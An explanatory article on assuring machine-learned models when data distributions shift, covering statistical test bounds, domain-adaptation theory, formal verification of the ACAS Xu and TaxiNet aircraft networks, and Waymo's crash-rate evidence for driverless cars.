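# Assuring Learned Models When the Data Change

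## What counts as evidence about a learned model, and how changing data weaken it

A learned model is a function whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to data. For a neural network that reads road signs, for example, an engineer fixes the general form of the calculation, which may contain millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure then gradually changes those numbers until the outputs agree with the labels people have given to a large collection of photographs. Engineers have built or proposed learned models for aircraft, cars, weather forecasts, chemistry simulations and robots. Before anyone relies on one, somebody has to supply assurance, which consists of evidence and an argument linking that evidence to the claim that the model will meet a stated requirement in use.

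For ordinary software, an assurance argument starts from a specification. Engineers break a requirement such as "stop the train before a red signal" into smaller ones and trace each to particular lines of code. This is mostly impossible with a learned model, because people usually use one when nobody can write the specification down. No one can state, in terms of pixel values, what makes something a picture of a stop sign, so people can only point to examples. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), a survey of methods for producing assurance evidence, therefore treats the data as encoding the requirements. A gap in the data is then a gap in the requirements. If the data include no photographs of signs under snow, the development process has not specified what the model should do with snow, even though the people who ordered the model surely had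 a preference.

The routine check is to keep some labelled data out of training and measure the model's error on them, called the held-out error. This is a good estimate of future error if future cases have the same probabilities as the cases in the dataset. Those probabilities are the training distribution, and the probabilities met in use are the deployment distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the deployment distribution and the distribution that produced the training or test data. The held-out error does not reflect it, because the held-out cases come from the same source as the rest of the data.

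### Three kinds of evidence

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The property might be that a network still classifies a given photograph as "stop sign" after any alteration that changes no pixel by more than some small amount. Some tools search for any combination of values that would violate the property. Others compute a region guaranteed to contain every output the network could produce, and check that the whole region is acceptable. The proof holds however rare or common each input is, but relying on it in the future assumes that inputs will lie inside the stated set and that the property is the one people need. This is a weakness for images. As Ashmore and colleagues point out, a small region around a point in pixel space corresponds to no recognisable change in the world, so a proof about contrast or pixel noise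 doesn't establish how rain would affect the model.

Exhaustive testing, taken literally, means running every relevant case, which is infeasible even for small images. A black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels can take 2^64 forms, about 1.8 × 10^19, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 585 years. At 28 by 28 pixels and 256 shades of grey, the count is 256^784, or roughly 10^1888. Nearly all of these are meaningless speckle that no camera will ever record, but nobody has a list of the rest, and there are still far too many of them to run. In practice, exhaustive testing of anything with many inputs therefore means sampling enough cases to bound the failure rate, and the bound assumes that the sample came from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

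Behavioural examination means judging a model by its responses to chosen probes and stress tests, without proof or full coverage. DeepTest, a tool for driving networks that Ashmore and colleagues describe, adds synthetic fog or lens distortion to road images and checks whether the output stays the same. It needs no labels for the altered images, because fog should not change the correct answer. Such tests can find failures that a random sample would almost never contain. The examiner has to assume that the probes resemble the difficulties the model will meet, which depends on having thought of the right ones. Researchers have tried to reduce the role of luck by measuring how much of the network's internal structure the tests exercise, but Ashmore and colleagues found no demonstrated benefit from reaching any particular level of coverage.

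### How data change

A spam filter illustrates most of the ways in which data shift. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical filter trained on one group of users' mail and then used for a new user. The new user receives more invoices and fewer newsletters, but people broadly agree on what spam is. This is covariate shift, in which the frequency of the inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same.

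Now suppose the user cancels a gym membership. The gym's weekly offer still arrives with the same wording, but the user no longer wants it. The correct output for the same input has changed, which is concept shift. Whether a change counts as covariate or concept shift can depend on what the model observes. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out, so that a learned model of its motion becomes dangerously inaccurate. If the model does not observe wear, this is concept shift, because the same command now produces a different movement. If the model's inputs included a measurement of wear, the same deterioration would be a covariate shift towards high values of wear.

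Data are non-stationary when their distribution changes over time, during training, in use or both. For example, fraudulent messages are about parcels in December and tax refunds in spring. A team that retrains its fraud filter every month to keep up still has an ageing test set, and each retraining also produces a different function. A proof about last month's parameters, or the number of tests last month's model passed, does not carry over to this month's model unless someone can bound how much the update changed the model.

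Self-induced shift is a change in a model's inputs caused by its own outputs. If a navigation app sends every driver down a quiet side street, the street becomes crowded, and the app's next inputs reflect that congestion. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, note that what a user types to a chatbot may depend on its earlier responses, so specifying a probability distribution over messages does not establish that future conversations will follow it. The shift can occur even when nothing changes in the outside world. Observing it requires a rollout, a run in which the model's outputs feed back, directly or through its surroundings, as its next inputs. A test set of separate, independently chosen cases does not include this feedback. An error early in a rollout can lead to inputs unlike anything in the training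 data (out-of-distribution inputs), where the model makes larger errors.

Changing data affect the three kinds of evidence differently. A proof still holds under any covariate shift that keeps inputs within the stated set, because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. A sampled failure rate may not hold under the same shift, because it is an average weighted by those frequencies. Concept shift can undermine both kinds of evidence. The proved property still holds but may no longer be what anyone wants, and the test labels may now be wrong.

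### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose a model passes every one of n tests. Write p for the unknown probability that it fails on a randomly drawn case. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

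(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n, and 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one such test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, which would require a prior view of how likely each rate is.

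The rule is old, and many fields use it. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. The team applied it to published series with no major vascular injuries that led to death or loss of a limb, and found that the data were compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000 for one series and as much as 12 in 100 for another. In the nuclear industry, the computer-based system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B in England went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands.

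That last case comes from Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, which also lists the conditions that IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, sets for using the formula. The test cases must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, the runs must be independent, some mechanism must detect any failure, and there must be more than 100 tests with no failures. A reactor protection system meets most of these conditions fairly easily because it resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and the correct response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut down. For a learned model, somebody has to supply the correct output for each test, and 3,000 consecutive frames from one drive are nothing like 3,000 independent tests. Instead of taking independence for granted, Salako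 and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include the assessor's doubts about it when they derive conservative bounds from failure-free testing.

A mismatch between tests and use can cost far more than the formula suggests. Say that 2% of deployment cases are of a kind that the 3,000 tests never included. For the familiar 98%, the failure rate is at most 0.1%. For the rest there is no evidence, so the bound has to allow that the model fails every time:

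0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098

The bound has risen from 0.1% to about 2.1%, and more testing of the familiar kind barely lowers it. With 300,000 clean tests, it would still be 2.0%.

This can happen even when the tests include a few demands of the kind that becomes more common. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests, divided among five classes of demand in proportion to their expected frequency. The rarest class, expected in 0.2% of cases, gets six tests. If the expected frequencies hold, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 0.1%. They then suppose that the rare class makes up 10.2% of cases and the most common class shrinks to match. Six failure-free tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in the rare class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. The bound for the whole system therefore rises fortyfold, even though the software hasn't changed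 and no failure has occurred.

Their remedy is only 300 more clean tests of the rare class, which bring the bound under the shifted mix back to about 0.1%. If some other class gains the ten percentage points instead, the bound can still rise, at worst to a little over 0.2%. With 300 extra tests of every class, the original 0.1% holds for any mix in which no class exceeds its expected share by more than ten percentage points. But the calculation needs a list of the classes, and a tester who does not know that a class exists cannot give it 300 tests. With learned models, these unlisted classes are the main worry.

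### A bound that covers any shift

One can do without the list by measuring how far apart the two distributions are as wholes. Let the loss be a number between 0 and 1 that scores how bad an output is. For a classifier it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the average loss. Then

deployment risk ≤ test risk + TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions: take every possible set of cases, compare the probability that each distribution gives to it, and keep the largest difference. A "case" here is an input together with its correct output, so these are joint distributions, and the distance registers concept shift as well as covariate shift.

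The reason is a matter of bookkeeping. To turn one distribution into the other, remove a share TV of the cases and put different ones in their place. At worst the model handled all the removed cases perfectly and fails on all the new ones, so the average loss rises by TV and no more. With a test risk of 0.01 and a distance of 0.2, the deployment risk is at most 0.21. A model that is wrong once in a hundred tests could be wrong in use about once in five cases. Those two numbers alone permit no tighter bound, since the worst case just described can really occur. (The untested 2% above is an instance: a distance of 0.02 added to 0.001 gives 2.1% again.)

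The distance is hard to know, and it takes into account every possible set of cases, including sets that have nothing to do with the model's task. For example, a new camera might leave a faint pattern of noise that the old one never produced. Some set of images then has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows the model to fail on every case, even if the network ignores the noise completely. Ben-David and colleagues raise this problem for the version of the distance that compares only inputs. They also raise a worse one, which is that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of that distance for arbitrary distributions.

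### What unlabelled data can reveal

Their answer was to count only the differences that the model could be sensitive to. Call the test data the source, S, and the deployment data the target, T. Let H be the class of functions from which training picks its model, for example all networks of a given design. For two-way classification, every function h in H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

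- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of h on target and source.
- d(S, T), in full the HΔH-divergence, concerns disagreement. Take two functions in H and compare how often they give different answers on source inputs and on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce.
- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single function in H achieves.

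To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ, the sum of its error rates on the source and the target. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two functions disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than on the source, where they can disagree only if one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d(S, T) plus λ.

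The divergence d(S, T) is attractive because it can be estimated from inputs alone, without their correct outputs. One mixes unlabelled source and target inputs and trains a second classifier to tell which is which. If a classifier of suitable complexity does little better than chance, the divergence is small. A faint noise pattern that no function in H can detect does not increase it. Ben-David and colleagues also give a version for finite samples, which adds a term for sampling error that grows with the complexity of H. For modern networks this term can make the bound numerically useless. With a complexity (VC dimension) of one million and a million unlabelled inputs, the term exceeds 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The inequality is more useful as an account of the conditions for low error on the target data.

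One of those things is λ, which unlabelled data cannot supply. It includes the target error of h*, and measuring an error rate requires correct outputs to compare against. If every correct output in deployment flipped overnight, the inputs would look the same, so ε_S(h) and d(S, T) would not change, but λ could go from nearly 0 to nearly 1. People usually assume that λ is small because they expect some model to do well in both places. That assumption is often reasonable, but unlabelled data cannot test it.

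*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no method can guarantee low error on the target using labels from the source only, even when covariate shift holds and the divergence is small. Its simplest construction places points on a line at multiples of a tiny step. Source points sit on the odd multiples and all have the label 0, while target points sit on the even multiples and all have the label 1. The model is a threshold, with one label to the left of it and the other to the right. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both sets, so none changes its label. The divergence is tiny because any interval contains almost the same share of each set. But the best threshold for the source is wrong on nearly the whole target. If the target labels were all 0 instead, the same threshold would be perfect, and a learner with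 labels from the source only would receive the same data in both cases. Whatever model it outputs, the model's target error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

A matching theorem covers the case where λ is small but the divergence is large. Assuming covariate shift, as much of the literature does, therefore cannot replace either condition. Re-weighting the training examples to resemble the deployment inputs is not a reliable fix. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with indistinguishable data, and re-weighting makes learning succeed on one and fail on the other. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is a problem even for small images,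 because there are so many possible ones.

These are worst-case results, and the interleaved points are contrived. Ben-David and his co-authors acknowledge that adaptation plainly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. They want assumptions that an expert in the subject could judge. Sometimes an expert can, as with the assumption that a stop sign means the same thing in the next town, or that the laws of motion hold there too. Mukundan and colleagues argue that where nobody can defend such an assumption, a benchmark average cannot be defended as a guarantee for the intended use. The alternative is to collect correct outputs for cases from deployment. If a model has no failures on 300 randomly drawn, labelled deployment cases, that supports a failure rate of at most 1% without any theory of shift, as long as neither the deployment distribution nor the model changes.

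## Aircraft networks with formal proofs: collision avoidance and taxiing

Collision avoidance is one of the few tasks for which engineers can state in advance every input a learned model might receive. ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, began as a lookup table that gives advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined an early prototype with 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

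The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 units in total, and about 13,300 adjustable numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

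Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the inputs vary continuously, and an untested input between any two tested ones could produce a wrong answer.

### Splitting a network into cases

Each hidden unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, then outputs the sum if it is positive (the active case) and 0 otherwise (the inactive case). The unit is linear within each case, so fixing the case of every unit makes the whole network linear. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, can then decide whether any input in the stated set violates the property. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations of cases, about 2 × 10^90, so a solver has to rule out most of them without trying each one.

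Interval bounds do much of this work. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 2, and two units:

a = ReLU(x − 1)

b = ReLU(x)

y = b − a

Suppose the solver must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Since x is never negative, unit b is always active and the solver needn't split on it. Unit a's sum, x − 1, lies between −1 and 1, so a could be active or inactive. The output of a lies in [0, 1] and that of b in [0, 2]. The largest b minus the smallest a is 2, so these bounds don't prove the property and the solver splits on a.

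If x is at most 1, then a = 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1 and the property holds. If x is at least 1, then a = x − 1 has the interval [0, 1] and b = x has the interval [1, 2]. These intervals again give an upper bound of 2 on y.

This last bound is too loose. In the second case y = x − (x − 1) = x − x + 1, which is always 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent, so it computes x − x as [1, 2] − [1, 2] = [−1, 1], combining the value of b at x = 2 with the value of a at x = 1, although no single input produces both. Either of two remedies completes the proof. One is to keep the formulas and cancel the two x's. The other is to split the range into 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. On each half, the interval for x − x shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5], so y is at most 1.5.

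In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer produce looser ones in the next. Katz and colleagues' Reluplex algorithm therefore keeps the linear equations and tightens the bounds as it searches. It splits on a unit only after five attempts to repair that unit's values have failed. The researchers found that after Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

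### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Reluplex proved that none of the 42 networks tested ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying fast. It proved the same for an intruder directly ahead that is moving away more slowly than the drone. For a distant and much slower intruder, it proved on 41 of the 45 networks that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a fixed threshold, and it timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Reluplex also proved four properties that each concerned a single network, but timed out on a fifth, that the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large.

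Reluplex refuted the property that a particular network would output either "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". It found an input in the stated region for which the network gave neither advisory and disagreed with the lookup table. There had already been signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the researchers said that retraining would address it.

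Another property, that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder was distant and slow, failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers kept the networks and dropped the property, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating earlier advice and this was acceptable behaviour. A solver can determine whether a property holds, but people have to decide whether it should be required.

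The proofs that succeeded hold however the mix of air traffic changes, but each concerns a single answer to a single set of inputs.

### Two aircraft in motion

Good advice at one moment does not guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. The drone turns, the network receives new inputs a second later, and the advice may change. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the prototype prevents collisions throughout its operating range. They favoured the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight.

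They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. For each group of these states, their method computes where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice, then runs the network to check whether it would have given that advice. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. If the aircraft get that far apart, the method has found a complete path from a permitted start to a near-collision. The method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which keeps the number of network runs finite.

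The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without the rounding, the original networks also produced near-collisions. In one encounter, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when a turn command from the network brought it back.

A proof did succeed for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It covers the system with rounding and required 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. With a drone flying slightly slower, at 964.1 feet per second, the original networks could again produce a near-collision.

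Bak and Tran then checked whether random simulation would have found the problem. For each of two situations, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters drawn uniformly from the operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches must have contained none. By the 3/n rule, a batch of that size with no near-collisions supports an upper bound of 2 in a million on the failure rate. That bound can be correct even if the system steers some drones into danger, because the dangerous encounters are rare under the distribution the tester chose.

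These failures may not be rare under another distribution. In the same-altitude failures, the drone averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. An operator flying many slow drones near fast traffic would have more of these encounters than the simulations did, so the failure rate estimated from the simulations would be too low. The proof for fast drones would still hold, but it would not cover that fleet.

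### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round intermediate results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used this difference to cause failures. They tested small networks that classify handwritten digits or very small photographs, using images for which a verifier had certified that no slight alteration would change the classification. They darkened each image until the certificate only just held, took the altered version that came closest to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to it.

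They tested 64 images on each of five software implementations of the network's calculations, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found an altered image that the network misclassified, although the verifier had certified that no such image existed. They had deliberately moved the original images to the edge of what the verifier would certify, so this rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary proofs fail. The results do show that a claimed proof can be false for the program that runs, and that whether the same network fails can depend on the implementation.

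Jia and Rinard did not attack ACAS Xu, but Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their checks on accumulated rounding error do not guarantee a correct result. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) explain that DO-178C, the international standard for aircraft software, accepts formal methods but emphasises that they must be sound, meaning that whatever the tool establishes is true of the program. A result about source code doesn't carry over to the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. With the rounding step included, the network behaves like a large lookup table again, and Bak and Tran's method avoids much of this difficulty by running the network on each rounded input instead of reasoning about its layers.

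### A set of images that nobody can write down

The inputs to ACAS Xu are a few numbers with known ranges, but the input to TaxiNet is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. TaxiNet is a network in an experimental Boeing system for keeping aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. As with stop signs, nobody can define a realistic view of a taxiway in terms of pixels, so there is no defined set of inputs for a proof to cover.

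Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) used a second network to supply the set in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex, is a different researcher.) Their system performed a similar task on a runway, using grey images of only 8 by 16 pixels. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and reducing them was one of several simplifications that made verification tractable.

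The team trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's position and heading, plus two extra numbers for other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line was in view. Because verification tools require simple ReLU networks, the team then trained a smaller generator to imitate the first. They connected the smaller generator's output to the steering network, which produced a combined network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

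The rest of the analysis resembles that of ACAS Xu. The team divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over every state in the cell and every image the generator could produce for it. From those bounds, the team computed which cells the aircraft might occupy at the next step, and repeated the calculation. This guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position within its limits, provided that its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

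The guarantee covers far more images than anyone could test one by one, but only images that the generator can produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each of their 10,000 training images to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check can reveal that a generator omits things found in the training data, as it did for an alternative version that had lost sections of the centre line. It can't reveal conditions missing from the training data, which came from a flight simulator and a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because extreme values often produced flawed images. This was sensible, but it makes the set of images covered by the theorem depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

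Fog, rain or low sun could produce an image outside the generator's range. The theorem would still be true, but it wouldn't apply to that image. The team left other weather and times of day to future work. Extending the guarantee would require training a generator on such images and proving the result again, and the new proof could fail. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study of emergency braking that tried more elaborate generators, including one that produced colour images.

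### Error rates in place of images

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed TaxiNet without defining the images it receives. They divided its estimates into a few classes, ran it on 11,108 labelled images, and counted how often it reported each class for each true class. When the true heading class was 0, for example, TaxiNet reported 0 in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. When the true class was 2, it reported 2 in 51.6% of images and 0 in 37.7%.

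These frequencies replace both the camera and the network in a model of the moving aircraft. At each step the model draws an estimate at random according to the frequencies, the controller responds, and the aircraft moves. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. The calculation uses only the network's error rates, so the network's size doesn't matter. The team also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, and tried a runtime monitor that rejects images that fail a check during operation.

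The calculations are exact, but they use test results as inputs. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in use. The model also draws each error independently. For an aircraft that stays in heading class 2, the chance that TaxiNet reports class 0 three times in a row would be 0.377 cubed, or about 5%. If glare causes the error and lasts for all three images, the chance could be closer to 38%, and three wrong corrections in the same direction are more serious than one.

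Changed light therefore affects this analysis differently from the generator-based proof. It makes the error rates in the model wrong, and so the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway is wrong too. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet estimated the heading class correctly for 91.25% of images in a bright dataset and 53.87% in a dark one. Error rates calculated from the two datasets combined would be inaccurate for both conditions.

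Their remedy is a separate table for each condition. An expert lists the conditions and supplies data for each. The method calculates the probability of an error during a stretch of fixed length in each condition, then combines the stretches. If a bright stretch has a 1% chance of ending in an error and a dark one has a 10% chance, the chance of an error over both is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10, or 10.9%. The actual method also tracks the aircraft's position when the light changes, since an aircraft that enters the dark stretch off-centre is in more danger. Watson and colleagues derive further rules that bound the error probability when nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance. The method covers only changes among listed conditions. An unlisted condition such as snow needs its own data, just as Bishop and Povyakalo's rare classes of demand needed their own tests.

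### After retraining

All of these results concern networks with fixed weights. Suppose that retraining changes the output of the tiny network above from b − a to b − 0.4a. At x = 2, y is now 1.6, so the property that y never exceeds 1.5 is false. The old proof is still correct for the original network, but it doesn't apply to the retrained one. Similarly, if engineers retrain an ACAS Xu network to remove the inconsistency that Reluplex found, the proofs that succeeded no longer apply. In the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues describe, verification comes before deployment and updating comes after it, so an updated model has to return to verification.

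A new proof can reuse parts of the old one. If retraining had produced b − 0.9a instead, the earlier division into two cases would still work. For x of at least 1, y = 0.1x + 0.9, which is at most 1.1. Incremental verification saves time by reusing such a division, so the solver doesn't have to search again for units worth splitting on. It can also reuse bounds for any layers before the first changed weight. Sometimes the margin in the old proof is enough by itself. In the original network, y and a were each at most 1, so changing the weight on a by up to 0.5 cannot push y above 1.5.

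Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, reported that reusing work from earlier verification made verifying updated ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times as fast on average. The speedup should be largest when the update is small. A network retrained from a new random start may compute similar answers through quite different units, in which case the old splits are of little help.

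Solvers have also become much more capable since Reluplex. In 2022 the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition added problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But a network's parameter count is a poor guide to the range of inputs a proof covers. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, whereas several ACAS Xu properties cover a wide range of distances and speeds.

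Certification work in aviation has mostly excluded retraining during service. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Thales and other companies, considered only models whose learning ends before the system enters service. Certification work addresses changing conditions mainly through the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component is to work. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the parameters of this domain, trace them to the operating conditions of the whole system, and show that the training and test data are complete and representative for the domain. For TaxiNet, light level would have to be one of those parameters, and an applicant who wanted to include darkness would have to account for the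 53.87%.

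## Driverless cars: reliability counted in miles

Katz and colleagues proved properties of small collision-avoidance networks, but nobody can prove a whole driverless car safe in this way, because nobody can list everything it may meet in city traffic. Companies have relied heavily on driving instead. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service with about 4,000 driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver. This is probably the largest attempt so far to establish the reliability of learned models by using them.

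### How many miles would be enough

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If every mile carries the same risk, the 3/n rule applies with miles as the test cases. Dividing 3 by the human death rate gives about 275 million miles. The cars would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

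The preceding calculation is the easiest case because it assumes no deaths. If the cars are actually 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that they are safer. That would take roughly 500 years. The distance is so long because two similar death rates are hard to tell apart until many deaths have occurred. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

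The argument is older than driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that in 1990 they began writing about requirements that some safety-critical systems should fail less than once in a billion hours. To show this by the same rule, a single copy of such a system would have to run for about 340,000 years without failing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical testing could not establish reliability at this level, and that extrapolating from a program's record of improvement did not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, thought that combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would support stronger claims than testing alone,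 but not claims as strong as the requirements.

Driving has a much less demanding benchmark. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate in those requirements. This is why a large taxi fleet might be able to drive the necessary number of miles.

### What Waymo's miles have settled

Waymo counts all crashes, regardless of fault, that it has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

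| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, and treat the human rate as exact, so they don't allow for errors in that benchmark.

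Those errors are unlikely to reverse the result. Without any correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries depends on obtaining police reports, and Waymo classes a case as unknown when it can't get one. But even with nine serious-injury crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 84%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research body of American car insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It also found fewer injury crashes, with a rate per mile 81% lower than that of human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported a smaller difference for crashes of every severity, with 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human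 drivers. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance data partly address this objection, although they still include distracted drivers in both benchmarks. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, across 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance.

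Waymo has driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries on the streets where it operates, but not enough to show the same for deaths. Its total of 271.3 million miles is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, a figure that applies only if nobody dies. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If that crash counts, as it would under Waymo's rule of ignoring fault, the required distance rises to at least 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways and rural roads, so it is a poor match for a city taxi service. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

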